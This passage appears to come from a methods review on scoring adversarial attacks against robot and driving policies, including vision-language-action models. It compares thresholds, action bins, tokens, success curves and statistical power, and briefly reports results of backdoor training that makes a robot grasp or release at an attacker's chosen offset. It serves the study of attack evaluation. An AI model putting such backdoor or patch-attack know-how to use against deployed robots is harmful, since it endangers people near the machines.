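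*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed-loop version of step coverage called "attack precision". This is the share of steps in an episode at which the robot's action matches the target, averaged over episodes. One of the targets is to stand still. A robot may also pause briefly in a normal episode, so this score needs to be reported with the match rate without the attack.

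### Failing in a chosen way

Some attackers want the robot to fail in a particular way, for example by closing its gripper a few centimetres to the left of a cup. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, score this with a configured attack success rate. They study four failures in pick-and-place tasks: closing the gripper too early, grasping in the wrong place, opening the gripper too early, and releasing the object in the wrong place. For each one, the attacker chooses an offset in three dimensions. The evaluator then scores an episode as follows:

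1. Find the first moment when the gripper closes (for the two grasping failures) or opens (for the two releasing failures).
2. Take the gripper's position at that moment and subtract the position of the object or of the place where it should go. The result is the actual displacement.
3. Subtract the chosen offset and add up the absolute differences along the three axes. The attack succeeds if the total is below 0.03.

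The 0.03 is a tolerance, equal to 3 centimetres if the positions are in metres. Liu and colleagues write the tolerance as γ and the offset as Δ. Because the rule adds the errors along each axis, an error of 0.02 on each of two axes totals 0.04 and fails, although the straight-line error is only 0.028. The rule scores the early closing and opening by position, not by time.

The task failure rate, the share of episodes in which the robot does not complete its task, could not replace this score. A robot can fail by freezing, knocking the cup over or grasping beside it, but only the last may match the attacker's plan. Many failures also happen without an effective attack. In Han and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch in view and 39.5% with an ordinary patch. An adapted version of an earlier attack raised the failure rate to only 42.3%.

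The configured rate also shows which failures an attack can produce, whereas a single task failure rate would combine them. On one group of simulated tasks, standard backdoor training scored over 97% for misplaced grasps and misplaced releases, but 23.4% for early closing and 0% for early opening. Liu and colleagues' method scored at least 98.6% on all four.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked policy meets their criteria. If the chosen offset were only 0.02, a gripper that closed exactly at the object's recorded position would pass. The 0% result for early opening suggests that normal runs rarely meet that criterion on those tasks, but measuring how often unattacked runs meet the criterion for each failure would settle the question.

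The configured rate uses only the gripper's first closing or opening, so it also does not show whether the task failed. An attack counts as successful even if the robot grasps at the chosen offset, lets go and then picks up the object correctly. Reporting the task failure rate for the same episodes would show how often this happens.

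## Dividing continuous actions into classes

An evaluator can also cut the action range into intervals, or bins, and treat each one as a class. Steering might count as "left" below −0.15, "right" above 0.15 and "straight" in between. An attack then succeeds if it moves the action into a different class, which is the same criterion used for labels. But success depends on where the clean action lies as well as on how far the attack moves it.

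| Clean action | Attacked action | Deviation | Change of class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.02 | straight to right | success |
| 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.84 | none | failure |
| −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | none | failure |
| −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | left to right | success |

The second attack fails even though it changes a gentle right turn into full lock, moving the steering 42 times as far as the first attack does.

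If clean actions are spread evenly over a class of width w, a deviation d smaller than w moves the action out of the class with probability d/w. The "straight" class is 0.3 wide, so a deviation of 0.03 succeeds on 10% of its frames and a deviation of 0.15 on half of them. A deviation further to the right never succeeds on frames in the "right" class. The success rate therefore depends on how many test frames lie close to a boundary, where noise can also change the class.

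With binning, the evaluator still has to choose numbers, but they set the bin boundaries instead of a threshold on the deviation.

### Steering as three classes

Chernikova and colleagues attacked steering models that output one of three classes and models that output a continuous angle. They set the class boundaries at −0.15 and 0.15 on the scaled angles, or 3.75 degrees either way, after looking at the histogram and consulting experts. About 70% of the 33,608 images fell into the straight class and 15% into each of the other two. A network based on the Epoch model classified the images with 90% accuracy and one based on an Nvidia design with 86%, compared with about 70% for a model that always answered "straight".

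Because the networks now had decision boundaries, Chernikova and colleagues could use Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each of 300 images, they tried to change the prediction to each of the two wrong classes. Every attempt succeeds when the perturbation has no size limit, so they reported the size needed. All attempts on the Epoch network succeeded with a Euclidean norm of 0.82 or less, while those on the Nvidia network required up to 121.01.

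An image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours has 49,152 values. A norm of 0.82 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.0037 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one brightness step in 255. The second figure, 121.01, is hard to believe on the same scale. An attacker could replace any image with plain grey at a norm of no more than 111, yet Chernikova and colleagues describe the attacked images as very similar to the originals, only darker. If 121.01 refers to pixel values from 0 to 255, it equals 0.47 on the scale from 0 to 1. The Nvidia network would then be the easier one to attack, contrary to their suggestion that its complexity makes it more robust.

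These networks never compute an angle, so a success rate of 100% does not show how far the car would turn. The regression attack targets a version of the Epoch network that does predict the angle. Chernikova and colleagues ran it on 100 images and compared the squared error with and without the attack. The attack multiplied the squared error by 2.4 for the median image, by more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and by 69 at most. The perturbation's norm was below 0.57 for 90% of the images.

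The errors under attack were small despite the ratio of 69. The largest squared error was 0.014, or an error of 0.12 (3 degrees). If the ratio and this maximum cover the same images, the image with the ratio of 69 had an error of at most 0.36 degrees before the attack. Errors without an attack were no larger than 0.045, so no attack moved the angle by more than about 0.16, and the success rate would be 0% at Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

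The criterion explains only part of the gap between 100% and 0%. The regression attack balanced increases in error against the size of the change to the image and had no boundary to reach, so it could probably have moved the angle further with larger perturbations. A 3-degree error can also be harmful, since under the bicycle model it would move a car almost a metre sideways in one second at 10 m/s.

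### Percentages of the clean action

In an example from Chernikova and colleagues, the regression attack changed the angle for one image from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, which they report as a 47.5% change (2 divided by 4.25 is 47.1%). On the scaled axis, the angle went from −0.17 to −0.09, crossing the boundary at −0.15. With three classes, this attack would count as a success because it turned "left" into "straight". A change from −6.25 to −4.25 degrees is just as large but would count as a failure because both angles are "left".

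Judging by the squared errors, this was probably one of the attack's best results. The clean prediction had a squared error of 0.0016, so it was 0.04 from the correct angle. If the attack moved the prediction away from the correct angle, as intended, the correct angle was −0.21 and the squared error rose to 0.0144. Chernikova and colleagues print 0.05 for this image, but 0.0144 agrees with the maximum of 0.014 that they report for the whole test.

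At other clean angles, the same two-degree change gives very different percentages:

| Clean angle | Two degrees as a percentage of it |
|---|---|
| 20° | 10% |
| 4.25° | 47% |
| 1° | 200% |
| 0.1° | 2,000% |
| 0° | undefined |

A threshold of 50% would require a change of 10 degrees in the first row but only 0.05 degrees in the fourth. An attack that fully straightens the wheels always scores 100%, whether the car was in a hairpin bend or a tenth of a degree off straight. About 70% of the recorded angles are within 3.75 degrees of zero, so the measure is least stable on the most common frames, and a few nearly straight frames can dominate an average. Dividing every change by the same number, such as the width of the range, avoids these problems.

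The ratio of squared errors has the same defect. Its denominator is the model's error without an attack, so when the model was almost exactly right on an image, a small deviation can produce a very large ratio.

### Robot actions as tokens

Some policies divide the action into classes themselves. Many robot policies are built on language models, which output tokens, numbered units from a fixed vocabulary. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of such policies, the most common way to represent an action is to divide each dimension into bins, typically 256, and give each bin a token.

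*OpenVLA* (2024) divides each action dimension into 256 equal-width bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions. An earlier policy, RT-2, used the minimum and maximum instead, so a few extreme actions could make every bin wider.

A move to the adjacent bin changes the action by 1/256 of the interval, or about 0.4%. For the arm in the earlier example, if the interval equals the full range, that is 0.39 millimetres of movement or 0.11 degrees of rotation. The token still changes, just as it would if the arm had moved from one end of the interval to the other. Wang and colleagues write that a shift to the adjacent bin has "minimal impact" on what the robot does.

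Counting changed tokens therefore amounts to setting a threshold of just under one bin. An evaluator can make the count less strict by ignoring changes of up to k bins, which sets a threshold of Δ = k/256 of the interval. The choice of threshold can also change which policy appears more accurate. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) retrained OpenVLA on more varied instructions and compared its tokens with those of human demonstrations. The share of exact matches fell slightly, while the share within five bins rose significantly.

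Treating bins as unordered classes also affects how an attacker searches. Models that output classes usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability given to the correct class. *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) points out that this loss penalizes a wrong steering class equally, however far it is from the correct one. If the correct bin is 100, an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy raises the loss as much by shifting that bin's probability to bin 101 as by shifting it to bin 255.

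Wang and colleagues compared this label-based objective with their distance-based attack, which pushes the action towards the farther end of the range. The distance-based attack uses the order of the bins by averaging their positions, weighted by the model's probabilities. For movement along one axis, the label-based attack reached 14.1% of the largest possible deviation and the distance-based attack 21.0%. Both made the robot fail 99.8% of its simulated tasks, so the extra deviation did not change the failure rate. With patches made from recordings of real robots, the deviations were 26.7% and 32.6%.

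### What attacks on these policies count

Attacks on token-based policies from 2025 and 2026 mostly score failed tasks or decoded actions, meaning the movements that the tokens stand for.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* counts task failures, as *When Alignment Fails* and *AttackVLA* do, and adds a second score that gives partial credit when the attack only delays the robot. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports OpenVLA's task success rate and a similarity score, e^(−d), where d is the average distance between the model's clean and attacked actions. The similarity was 0.48 for the paper's optimized patch and 0.52 for a random patch. These scores correspond to distances of about 0.73 and 0.65, so the optimized patch moved the action only about 12% further than the random one.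 A count of changed tokens would probably be high for both patches and hide even this difference.

*FreezeVLA* (2025), which tries to make the robot stop responding, comes closest to scoring tokens. Its success rate is the share of attacked images that leave the policy consistently frozen. The attack targets a special "do nothing" token for OpenVLA and the token that ends the output for two other policies. Targeting a particular token is reasonable here because the token means that the robot does not move.

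A token change is also hard to compare across policies, because tokens don't always stand for one dimension at one moment:

- The FAST method, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes it, rewrites each dimension's movement over time as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds their sizes and compresses the result into tokens. One changed token can alter every action in a chunk.
- MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA, compresses ten future actions into seven tokens with a learned code, according to *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025). Neighbouring token numbers in such a code need not stand for similar movements.

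Some policies use no action tokens. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for turning actions into tokens and argues that decoded actions provide a common reference across different vocabularies. The same reasoning supports comparing attacks by their effect on decoded actions.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that corrupt a policy's stored parameters instead of its input. It uses the same measure, the distance between the clean and corrupted actions, for policies that generate actions as tokens, as direct values or by refining noise. That distance needs to be compared with the ordinary size of the policy's actions, which was 0.169 for OpenVLA but 0.804 for a version that outputs continuous values. A deviation of 0.3 is almost twice the ordinary size for the first and little more than a third of it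 for the second.

The type of token can limit which attacks will run. Two of Wang and colleagues' attacks rely on binned actions, so *AttackVLA* could not test them on a policy that uses FAST. It found that this policy was the most robust of three and OpenVLA the most vulnerable, and attributed the difference to OpenVLA's simpler bins. The evidence for this is thin, because the third policy, SpatialVLA, also uses bins, but one of those attacks made it fail only 39% of its tasks, compared with 100% for OpenVLA. Since the policies differ in other ways, isolating the effect of the tokens would require training the same policy once with each kind of token.

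### Where classes fit the action

Classes are the right choice when the machine has only a few states. A gripper that either opens or closes is the clearest case, because its behavior changes only when the policy's output crosses the controller's switching point. Gao and colleagues check for gripper inversion at each step with a yes-or-no test, separate from the deviation.

The evaluator should apply this test to the gripper's state, not its token. OpenVLA uses 256 bins for every dimension, including the gripper, so the gripper token could change from the last bin to the one before it while the gripper stays closed. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) describes a policy with 256 bins for each movement dimension but a two-valued token for the gripper, so every change of that token is a real change of state.

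*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) makes a similar case for steering, using a model trained on 200 steering classes and arguing that real steering angles are often discrete because of mechanical limits. This justifies ignoring changes too small for the mechanism to carry out, but not counting a move of one class as a successful attack, because the smallest step a car can make may still be harmless.

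Bins can also match distinct manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Few sensible actions lie between the two, so few clean actions are near the boundary, and crossing it usually takes a large change. Chernikova and colleagues wanted the car's direction in order to predict one kind of manoeuvre, lane changes. But a single steering angle identifies a manoeuvre poorly. An angle of 0.2 may belong to a lane change or an ordinary bend, and the angles on real roads run continuously through 0.15. Classes based on the car's path over several seconds would better separate lane changes from bends.

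An evaluator who needs steering classes can reduce the boundary effect by reporting each pair of classes separately. With boundaries at −0.15 and 0.15, every change from left to right is a deviation of more than 0.3, but a change from straight to right can be a very small one. Requiring a minimum deviation as well as a change of class excludes these trivial successes. It still misses attacks that turn a gentle right into full lock, because both are in the same class. An evaluator can detect those only by measuring the deviation itself.

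## What a pass/fail score hides

A success rate records whether each deviation exceeded the threshold, but not by how much. Deng and colleagues compared five attacks on a road image for which the model's clean action was −0.0423. The table shows how far each attack moved that action and whether the attack counts as a success at their threshold of 0.3. The values in degrees assume that an action of 1 means 25 degrees.

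| Attack | Attacked action | Deviation | Degrees | Result at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 0.0308 | 0.073 | 1.8 | failure |
| Opt | 0.2665 | 0.309 | 7.7 | success |
| AdvGAN | 0.3649 | 0.407 | 10.2 | success |
| AdvGAN_uni | 0.4658 | 0.508 | 12.7 | success |
| Opt_uni | 0.6737 | 0.716 | 17.9 | success |

Opt and Opt_uni each count as one success, although Opt passed the threshold by about a fifth of a degree and Opt_uni moved the steering more than twice as far as Opt did. IT-FGSM gets the same score as an attack that does nothing, although it changed the steering from 1.1 degrees on one side to 0.8 degrees on the other.

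A change of sign means little when the steering angle is this close to straight ahead, but the size of the change could matter. Under the bicycle model, a steering deviation of 1.8 degrees held for one second at 36 km/h moves a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase about 0.6 metres sideways.

### The success curve and its area

The success curve S(t), the share of attempts with a deviation above t, preserves the sizes of the deviations. Its value at t = Δ is the attack success rate. For the five deviations in the table, the curve starts at 100% and drops 20 percentage points at each deviation, first at 0.073 and last at 0.716, where it reaches zero.

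The area under the curve equals the mean deviation. A deviation d is the length of the interval from 0 to d, so

d = ∫₀^∞ 1[t < d] dt

where 1[t < d] equals 1 if t is less than d and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over all attempts turns this term into the share of attempts with a deviation above t, which is S(t):

mean of d = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt

For the five attacks, the area is 0.073 × 100% + 0.236 × 80% + 0.098 × 60% + 0.101 × 40% + 0.208 × 20%, or 0.403. This is also the mean of the five deviations.

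A single point on the curve only loosely constrains this mean. If a reader knows only that four of the five deviations exceed 0.3, the mean could range from 0.24, if those four barely pass and the fifth is zero, to 0.89, if the four attacks push the steering to the end of its scale and the fifth just misses the threshold.

In *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, Bi and Bennett (2003) introduced the same plot upside down for prediction errors. Their curve shows the share of predictions within each tolerance, so it equals 1 − S(t), and the area above it is the mean error. For one model in an industrial example, that area was 0.2209 and the mean absolute error was 0.2215. The small gap is probably because they join the points with straight lines, and a staircase would give the exact mean.

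They also plot a model that always predicts the average, so readers can see how much better the other models are. For an attack, the equivalent is a second success curve for random noise with the same budget.

### When two curves cross

Suppose attack A moves every action by 0.16, while attack B moves 30% of the actions by 1.0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
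| Success rate at Δ = 0.1 | 100% | 30% |
| Success rate at Δ = 0.2 | 0% | 30% |
| Mean deviation | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Median deviation | 0.16 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.16 | 1.0 |

Attack A's success rate is 70 percentage points higher than attack B's at a threshold of 0.1 and 30 points lower at 0.2. The curves cross at 0.16, so if an evaluator reports only one threshold, that choice determines which attack wins. B has the larger mean, while A has the larger median. If one attack had the higher success rate at every threshold, it would also have the larger mean.

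Bi and Bennett describe the same choice between two prediction models, one that fits almost all the data loosely and another that fits it tightly but fails catastrophically on a few points. Which is better depends on what the user needs.

The success curve also leaves out direction and order, so it is the same whether attack A always steers the car one way or alternates between left and right.

*ROC curves for regression* keeps the direction of prediction errors by plotting over-estimation against under-estimation. For steering, an evaluator could draw one success curve for deviations to the left and another for those to the right. The order of errors also matters because an attack that succeeds at one step may fail at later ones, as Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues point out in *ACADIA* (2022).

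### Mean error, its logarithm and two limits

*ACADIA* is a conference paper on attacks against policies that learn by trial and error. A closely related work, by Ali, Yurkovich and Bitrick, in *MI-RFGSM*, appears to be an unpublished manuscript. It argues that the usual success rate works only for discrete actions, and that average reward is a poor substitute because some attackers want to change one action at one moment. It proposes three scores:

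- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the clean and attacked actions. For a targeted attack, it is the distance between the target and the attacked action.
- Attack sensitivity is −log₁₀(MAE), so an MAE of 0.1 scores 1 and an MAE of 0.001 scores 3.
- Binned success rate is the share of actions that deviate by more than a limit B, or that fall within B of the target if the attack is targeted.

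The limit B in the binned success rate is the same as the threshold Δ or the tolerance τ. The metric does not divide the action range into classes, despite its name. Ali and colleagues ask for at least two limits because an attack that passes one might not pass a stricter one.

The logarithmic score rises as the deviation shrinks, which suits a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a small distance from the target. For an untargeted attack, a higher score means a weaker attack. In tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest untargeted attack had an MAE of 1.473 and scored −0.165, while the weakest had an MAE of 0.219 and scored 0.763.

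The logarithm of 0.219 would give a score of 0.66, not 0.763, so Ali and colleagues probably averaged the logarithms of separate measurements. That average gives small deviations extra weight and can reverse the ranking of two attacks. For example, an attack with deviations of 0.01 and 1.0 has a mean deviation of 0.505 and an average score of 1. An attack with two deviations of 0.2 has a mean of 0.2, but its lower score of 0.70 makes it look stronger. A single deviation of zero makes the average infinite, so attack B in the earlier example would have no usable score.

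The two limits are more informative. The next table compares an ordinary policy for Ant with one trained to withstand perturbed observations. The attacks are Carlini and Wagner's method with 1,000 steps; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps within a fixed budget; and FGSM, which takes a single step.

| Attack and policy | Success at 0.1 | Success at 1.0 | MAE |
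|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, ordinary | 99.3% | 87.6% | 1.47 |
| Carlini and Wagner, defended | 99.7% | 39.4% | 0.94 |
| PGD, ordinary | 97.1% | 63.8% | 1.15 |
| PGD, defended | 85.2% | 0.7% | 0.37 |
| FGSM, ordinary | 60.3% | 1.6% | 0.22 |
| FGSM, defended | 37.0% | 0% | 0.09 |

Against Carlini and Wagner's method, the defence cut the mean deviation by 36% and the success rate at a limit of 1.0 by more than half. Judged only by the success rate at 0.1, which rose slightly, the defence would seem useless. Against PGD, the defence cut the mean deviation by two thirds, but the success rate at 0.1 fell by only 12 points.

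Ali and colleagues also measured two curves that cross. They attacked other policies for the same robot, trained with a different learning method, and used limits of 0.2 and 0.3. These are the untargeted success rates:

| Policy | Attack | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% |
| No defence | PGD | 99% | 91% |
| First defence | Carlini and Wagner | 88% | 77% |
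| First defence | PGD | 99% | 0% |
| Second defence | Carlini and Wagner | 88% | 56% |
| Second defence | PGD | 93% | 15% |

Under the first defence, PGD's success rate is 11 points higher than that of Carlini and Wagner's method at a limit of 0.2, but 77 points lower at 0.3. Almost all of PGD's deviations must therefore lie between the two limits. Carlini and Wagner's method fell short of the lower limit more often, but most of its deviations exceeded the higher one.

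The manuscript's overview of its experiments lists Carlini and Wagner's method as the worst attack by success rate on this policy, but that is true only at 0.2. The figures do not show which attack is stronger for a given change to the input, because Ali and colleagues set a budget for PGD but not for Carlini and Wagner's method.

Two limits describe the curve well only if it falls near them. For PGD under the first defence, they place the mean deviation between about 0.2 and 0.3. For Carlini and Wagner's method, 77% of the deviations exceed 0.3 by an unknown amount, so the limits show only that the mean is at least 0.25.

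A badly placed limit can also make targeted attacks look alike. On the ordinary policy in the earlier table, five of the seven targeted attacks came within 1.0 of a randomly chosen target at least 99.97% of the time. With a limit of 0.1, the same five succeeded between 42.8% and 68.6% of the time. If each joint command runs from −1 to 1, two commands picked at random are within 1.0 of each other 75% of the time, so a command can often meet the looser limit by chance.

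### The statistical cost of two categories

Reducing a measurement to two categories also makes real differences harder to detect. The classic calculation is by Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, who wrote for psychologists who divide people into "high" and "low" scorers. He assumed that two normally distributed variables, X and Y, have a correlation of r, and asked what happens to the correlation when a researcher splits X at a cut-off c. The answer is that r shrinks by a factor

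e = φ(c) / √(p(1 − p))

where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c and p is the share of cases on one side of the cut-off.

The formula takes three steps to derive, with X scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

1. Let B be 1 when X is above c and 0 otherwise. The covariance of B and X is the integral of x·φ(x) from c to infinity, which equals φ(c).
2. The standard deviation of B is √(p(1 − p)), so the correlation between B and X is e.
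3. Y is r times X plus unrelated noise, so its correlation with B is e·r.

At the median, φ(0) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5, so e = 0.798 and e² = 2/π, or 0.637. The split variable therefore explains 64% as much of the variance in Y as the original. Cohen also gives 0.637 in his text, but his abstract has 0.647, apparently a misprint.

The same factor applies when an evaluator compares two attacks. Suppose their deviations are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means differ by a small amount s, measured in standard deviations. Their success rates then differ by about s·φ(c). With n attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate and 1/√n for a mean. Comparing success rates is therefore less sensitive by the factor e, so it takes 1/e² times as many attempts to detect the same difference.

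| Success rate | Distance of threshold from mean | e² | Attempts needed, relative to comparing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.637 | 1.6 times |
| 31% or 69% | 0.5 standard deviations | 0.581 | 1.7 times |
| 16% or 84% | 1 | 0.439 | 2.3 times |
| 7% or 93% | 1.5 | 0.269 | 3.7 times |
| 2% or 98% | 2.05 | 0.119 | 8.4 times |

The first four values of e² are Cohen's. The last comes from applying his formula to 98%, the average success rate of four of the attacks in the driving study. A success rate of exactly 100% or 0% gives no information about size.

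Cohen also expressed the loss as a number of discarded cases. With a correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a standard test detects the relationship 78% of the time. Splitting one variable at the median lowers this to 57%, the same as if the researcher had thrown away 30 of the 80 cases. Splitting both variables is like throwing away about 60% of the cases. An evaluator splits both when relating a yes-or-no attack score to a yes-or-no task result.

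Deviations are not normally distributed, since they cannot be negative and a few are often very large. Cohen estimated that his constants may be 1% to 15% higher with real data, which still leaves a substantial loss. Skew does not justify reducing data to two categories, according to *Dichot Not*, a collection of statisticians' comments that cites a 2003 article by Irwin and McClelland on this point.

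In later medical work, Royston and Altman argue that choosing an "optimal" cut-off from the data leads to serious bias, using a trial of treatment for a liver disease as their example. An evaluator who looks at the success curves before setting Δ, as Deng and colleagues did, risks the same bias.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes two equally strong attacks more likely to appear different. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Bi and Bennett recommend for comparing two curves, accounts for this by using the greatest vertical distance between the curves at any threshold. Suppose an evaluator makes 200 independent attempts with each of two equally strong attacks. At a threshold fixed in advance near the median, their success rates will differ by 10 points or more about 5% of the time. A gap that large will appear somewhere along the curves about 27% of the time. An evaluator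 who picks the threshold afterwards would need a gap of nearly 14 points to keep the false-positive rate at 5%.

### The case for pass/fail scores

Some safety limits are binary. A wheel is either over the lane line or not, and a gripper that switches at 0.5 either holds the cup or drops it. If harm begins abruptly at a known deviation, a safety engineer needs the share of deviations beyond that point, and differences below it are irrelevant. Cohen notes that splitting a variable can strengthen a correlation when the relationship is a step like this, though he considered such data uncommon in the behavioural sciences.

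This argument supports a threshold at the physical limit, which usually varies. For a half-metre displacement within one second, the limit under the bicycle model was 1.55 degrees at 36 km/h but only 0.17 degrees at 108 km/h. An evaluator can divide each deviation by the limit for its own frame and plot the success curve of these ratios. A one-degree deviation has a ratio of 0.65 at the lower speed and almost 6 at the higher one. The height of the curve at 1 is the pass/fail rate, and the rest of the curve shows how narrowly the attempts passed or failed.

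A rate is also easy to compute, has no units, fits in a table, and is familiar to readers from classifiers. It is easy to compare too, but only between studies that used the same threshold and the same budget. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, an article for medical researchers, says that grouping can help to present data but is unnecessary for the analysis. Curves are not necessarily hard to read, and Bi and Bennett found them far more persuasive in their consulting work than tables of mean squared errors.

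The strongest argument for a threshold is that a mean can hide rare extremes. Suppose attack C changes one action in a hundred by 1.0 and leaves the rest unchanged, while attack D changes every action by 0.02. Their mean deviations are 0.01 and 0.02, so D looks twice as strong. But D turns the wheels by only half a degree in each frame, while C turns them by 25 degrees in one frame out of a hundred. At a threshold of 0.3, C succeeds 1% of the time and D never does.

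Extreme values also make the mean less reliable, because a few attempts can shift it a long way. If deviations followed a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a Gaussian, comparing success rates at the median would need only half as many attempts as comparing means. The loss Cohen calculated therefore doesn't occur with every distribution. This exception is still a poor reason to publish only the success rate, since the evaluator has to measure every deviation to compute that rate.

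### What to report together

The evaluator should present the success curve first, with a curve for random noise on the same axes. If the curve is in a figure, the evaluator should also publish the deviations as data, so that other researchers can calculate the success rate at their own threshold. For an action with several dimensions, the evaluator also has to state which distance the curve uses.

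A table can summarize the curve with quantiles. The median is the deviation that half of the attempts exceed, and the 90th and 99th percentiles describe the largest deviations. Together with the mean, quantiles distinguish the attacks in the examples above. A and B have different medians and 90th percentiles, and the 99.5th percentile is 1.0 for C and 0.02 for D. To show the effect of an attack that rarely works, the table needs a percentile this high or the largest deviation observed.

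The evaluator should still report one success rate, at a threshold fixed before running the attacks and justified by the output range, the policy's ordinary error or a physical limit. The curve already shows the success rate at other thresholds, and the evaluator can present any that seem interesting afterwards as exploratory.

All of these figures need a measure of uncertainty. Ali and colleagues give standard deviations for their mean errors but none for their binned success rates. With 1,000 independent attempts, a 95% interval around a success rate of 50% extends about 3 points either way, and a 95% band for the whole curve extends about 4. If an attack never succeeds in 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 1%.

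Frames from one video are not independent, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. If the 5,614 frames in the driving study's test set were independent, the interval around a 50% success rate would be 1.3 points either way. If they are only as informative as 300 independent images, the interval is 5.7 points either way. The evaluator can allow for this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the results on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole drives or robot episodes instead of single frames. When two attacks use the same inputs, each resample should keep both attacks' results for an input together.

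## Whether a changed action changes the outcome

A robot may still complete its task after an attack pushes an action past any threshold, and an attack that stays below the threshold on every frame can still put a car in the wrong lane. In closed loop, the policy receives new observations after each wrong action and may correct the error, so the outcome depends on how errors accumulate and how well the policy recovers.

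### Feedback and accumulation

Let y be a robot arm's distance from its intended path. At each step the policy corrects part of the error, leaving a share ρ of it, and the attack adds a deviation u:

next y = ρ · y + u

If the attack acts only once, the error n steps later is ρⁿ · u, which shrinks towards zero when ρ is below 1. If the attack adds u at every step, the error instead grows towards u/(1 − ρ).

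Suppose the policy removes a fifth of the error at each step, so ρ is 0.8. One attack, "Jolt", pushes the arm 10 millimetres off its path once. Another, "Lean", pushes it 2.5 millimetres at every step. The table gives the arm's distance from its path.

| Step | Jolt | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 3 | 6.4 mm | 6.1 mm |
| 5 | 4.1 mm | 8.4 mm |
| 10 | 1.3 mm | 11.2 mm |

At a threshold of 5 millimetres per step, an open-loop measurement counts Jolt as a success and Lean as a failure. But if the gripper has 5 millimetres of clearance, Jolt spoils the grasp only if it occurs in the last four steps, while Lean spoils any grasp from its third step onwards.

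Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) make the same argument about steering in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. Errors that are unrelated from one frame to the next make a car wobble around its route, but a steady bias to one side eventually makes it crash.

Real policies can correct themselves less well than this model assumes. A policy that predicts action chunks cannot react until it has executed part of the chunk. FastWAM, the main policy in *PASA-KV*, predicts 32 actions and executes ten of them before its next observation, so a deviation of 1 millimetre per step can grow to 10 millimetres without correction. An attack that stays in view also alters the images that the policy needs for its corrections. If the arm reaches a state unlike its training data, the policy may steer it further away. In the model, ρ is then above 1, and the deviation caused by even a single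 push grows.

Some errors also cannot be undone, however good the robot's feedback is. For example, a robot that drops a glass cannot correct the mistake on the next frame.

### A bound on the lost return

In reinforcement learning, a policy earns a reward at each step. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ, the discount. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved a limit on how much expected return an attacker can take away by altering what the policy observes:

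largest loss ≤ α · D, with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

R is the size of the largest reward or penalty for one step. D measures how far an attacker can change the policy's choice of action. It is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions on a clean and a perturbed observation, over all states and allowed perturbations. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of actions under two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

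The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The attacker changes only the observation. The true state of the world stays the same, and the next state follows from that true state and the policy's action.
- Each state has a fixed set of allowed perturbations, which plays the part of the budget ε.
- The perturbation depends only on the current state, and the attacker's rule does not change over time. Zhang and colleagues leave other attackers to future work.
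- The discount is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

α contains a square because the effects of the attack accumulate. The attacker can change the action at each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that contribute much to the return, and each change can affect all later rewards.

This makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times R. But the return always lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200R. The bound therefore adds information only when D is below about 0.01. For a Gaussian steering policy with a standard deviation of 0.2, that corresponds to a shift of about 0.005 in the mean, or 0.25% of the range from −1 to 1. A shift of 0.3 gives a D of 0.55 and a bound of more than 10,000R, over 50 times the largest possible loss.

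For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the bound is even less informative. Two different actions, however close, never overlap as distributions, so D is 1 if the attack changes the action in any state. This is the same problem as counting every change as a success. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace D with a larger quantity that is easier to compute. For a Gaussian policy with one action dimension and a fixed standard deviation, this quantity is the shift in the mean divided by twice the standard deviation.

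The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the loss. If the attacker can barely change the action distribution, the loss must be small, but a large change may cause no loss, because the new action may be as good as the old one. The theorem therefore does not justify a threshold on the deviation.

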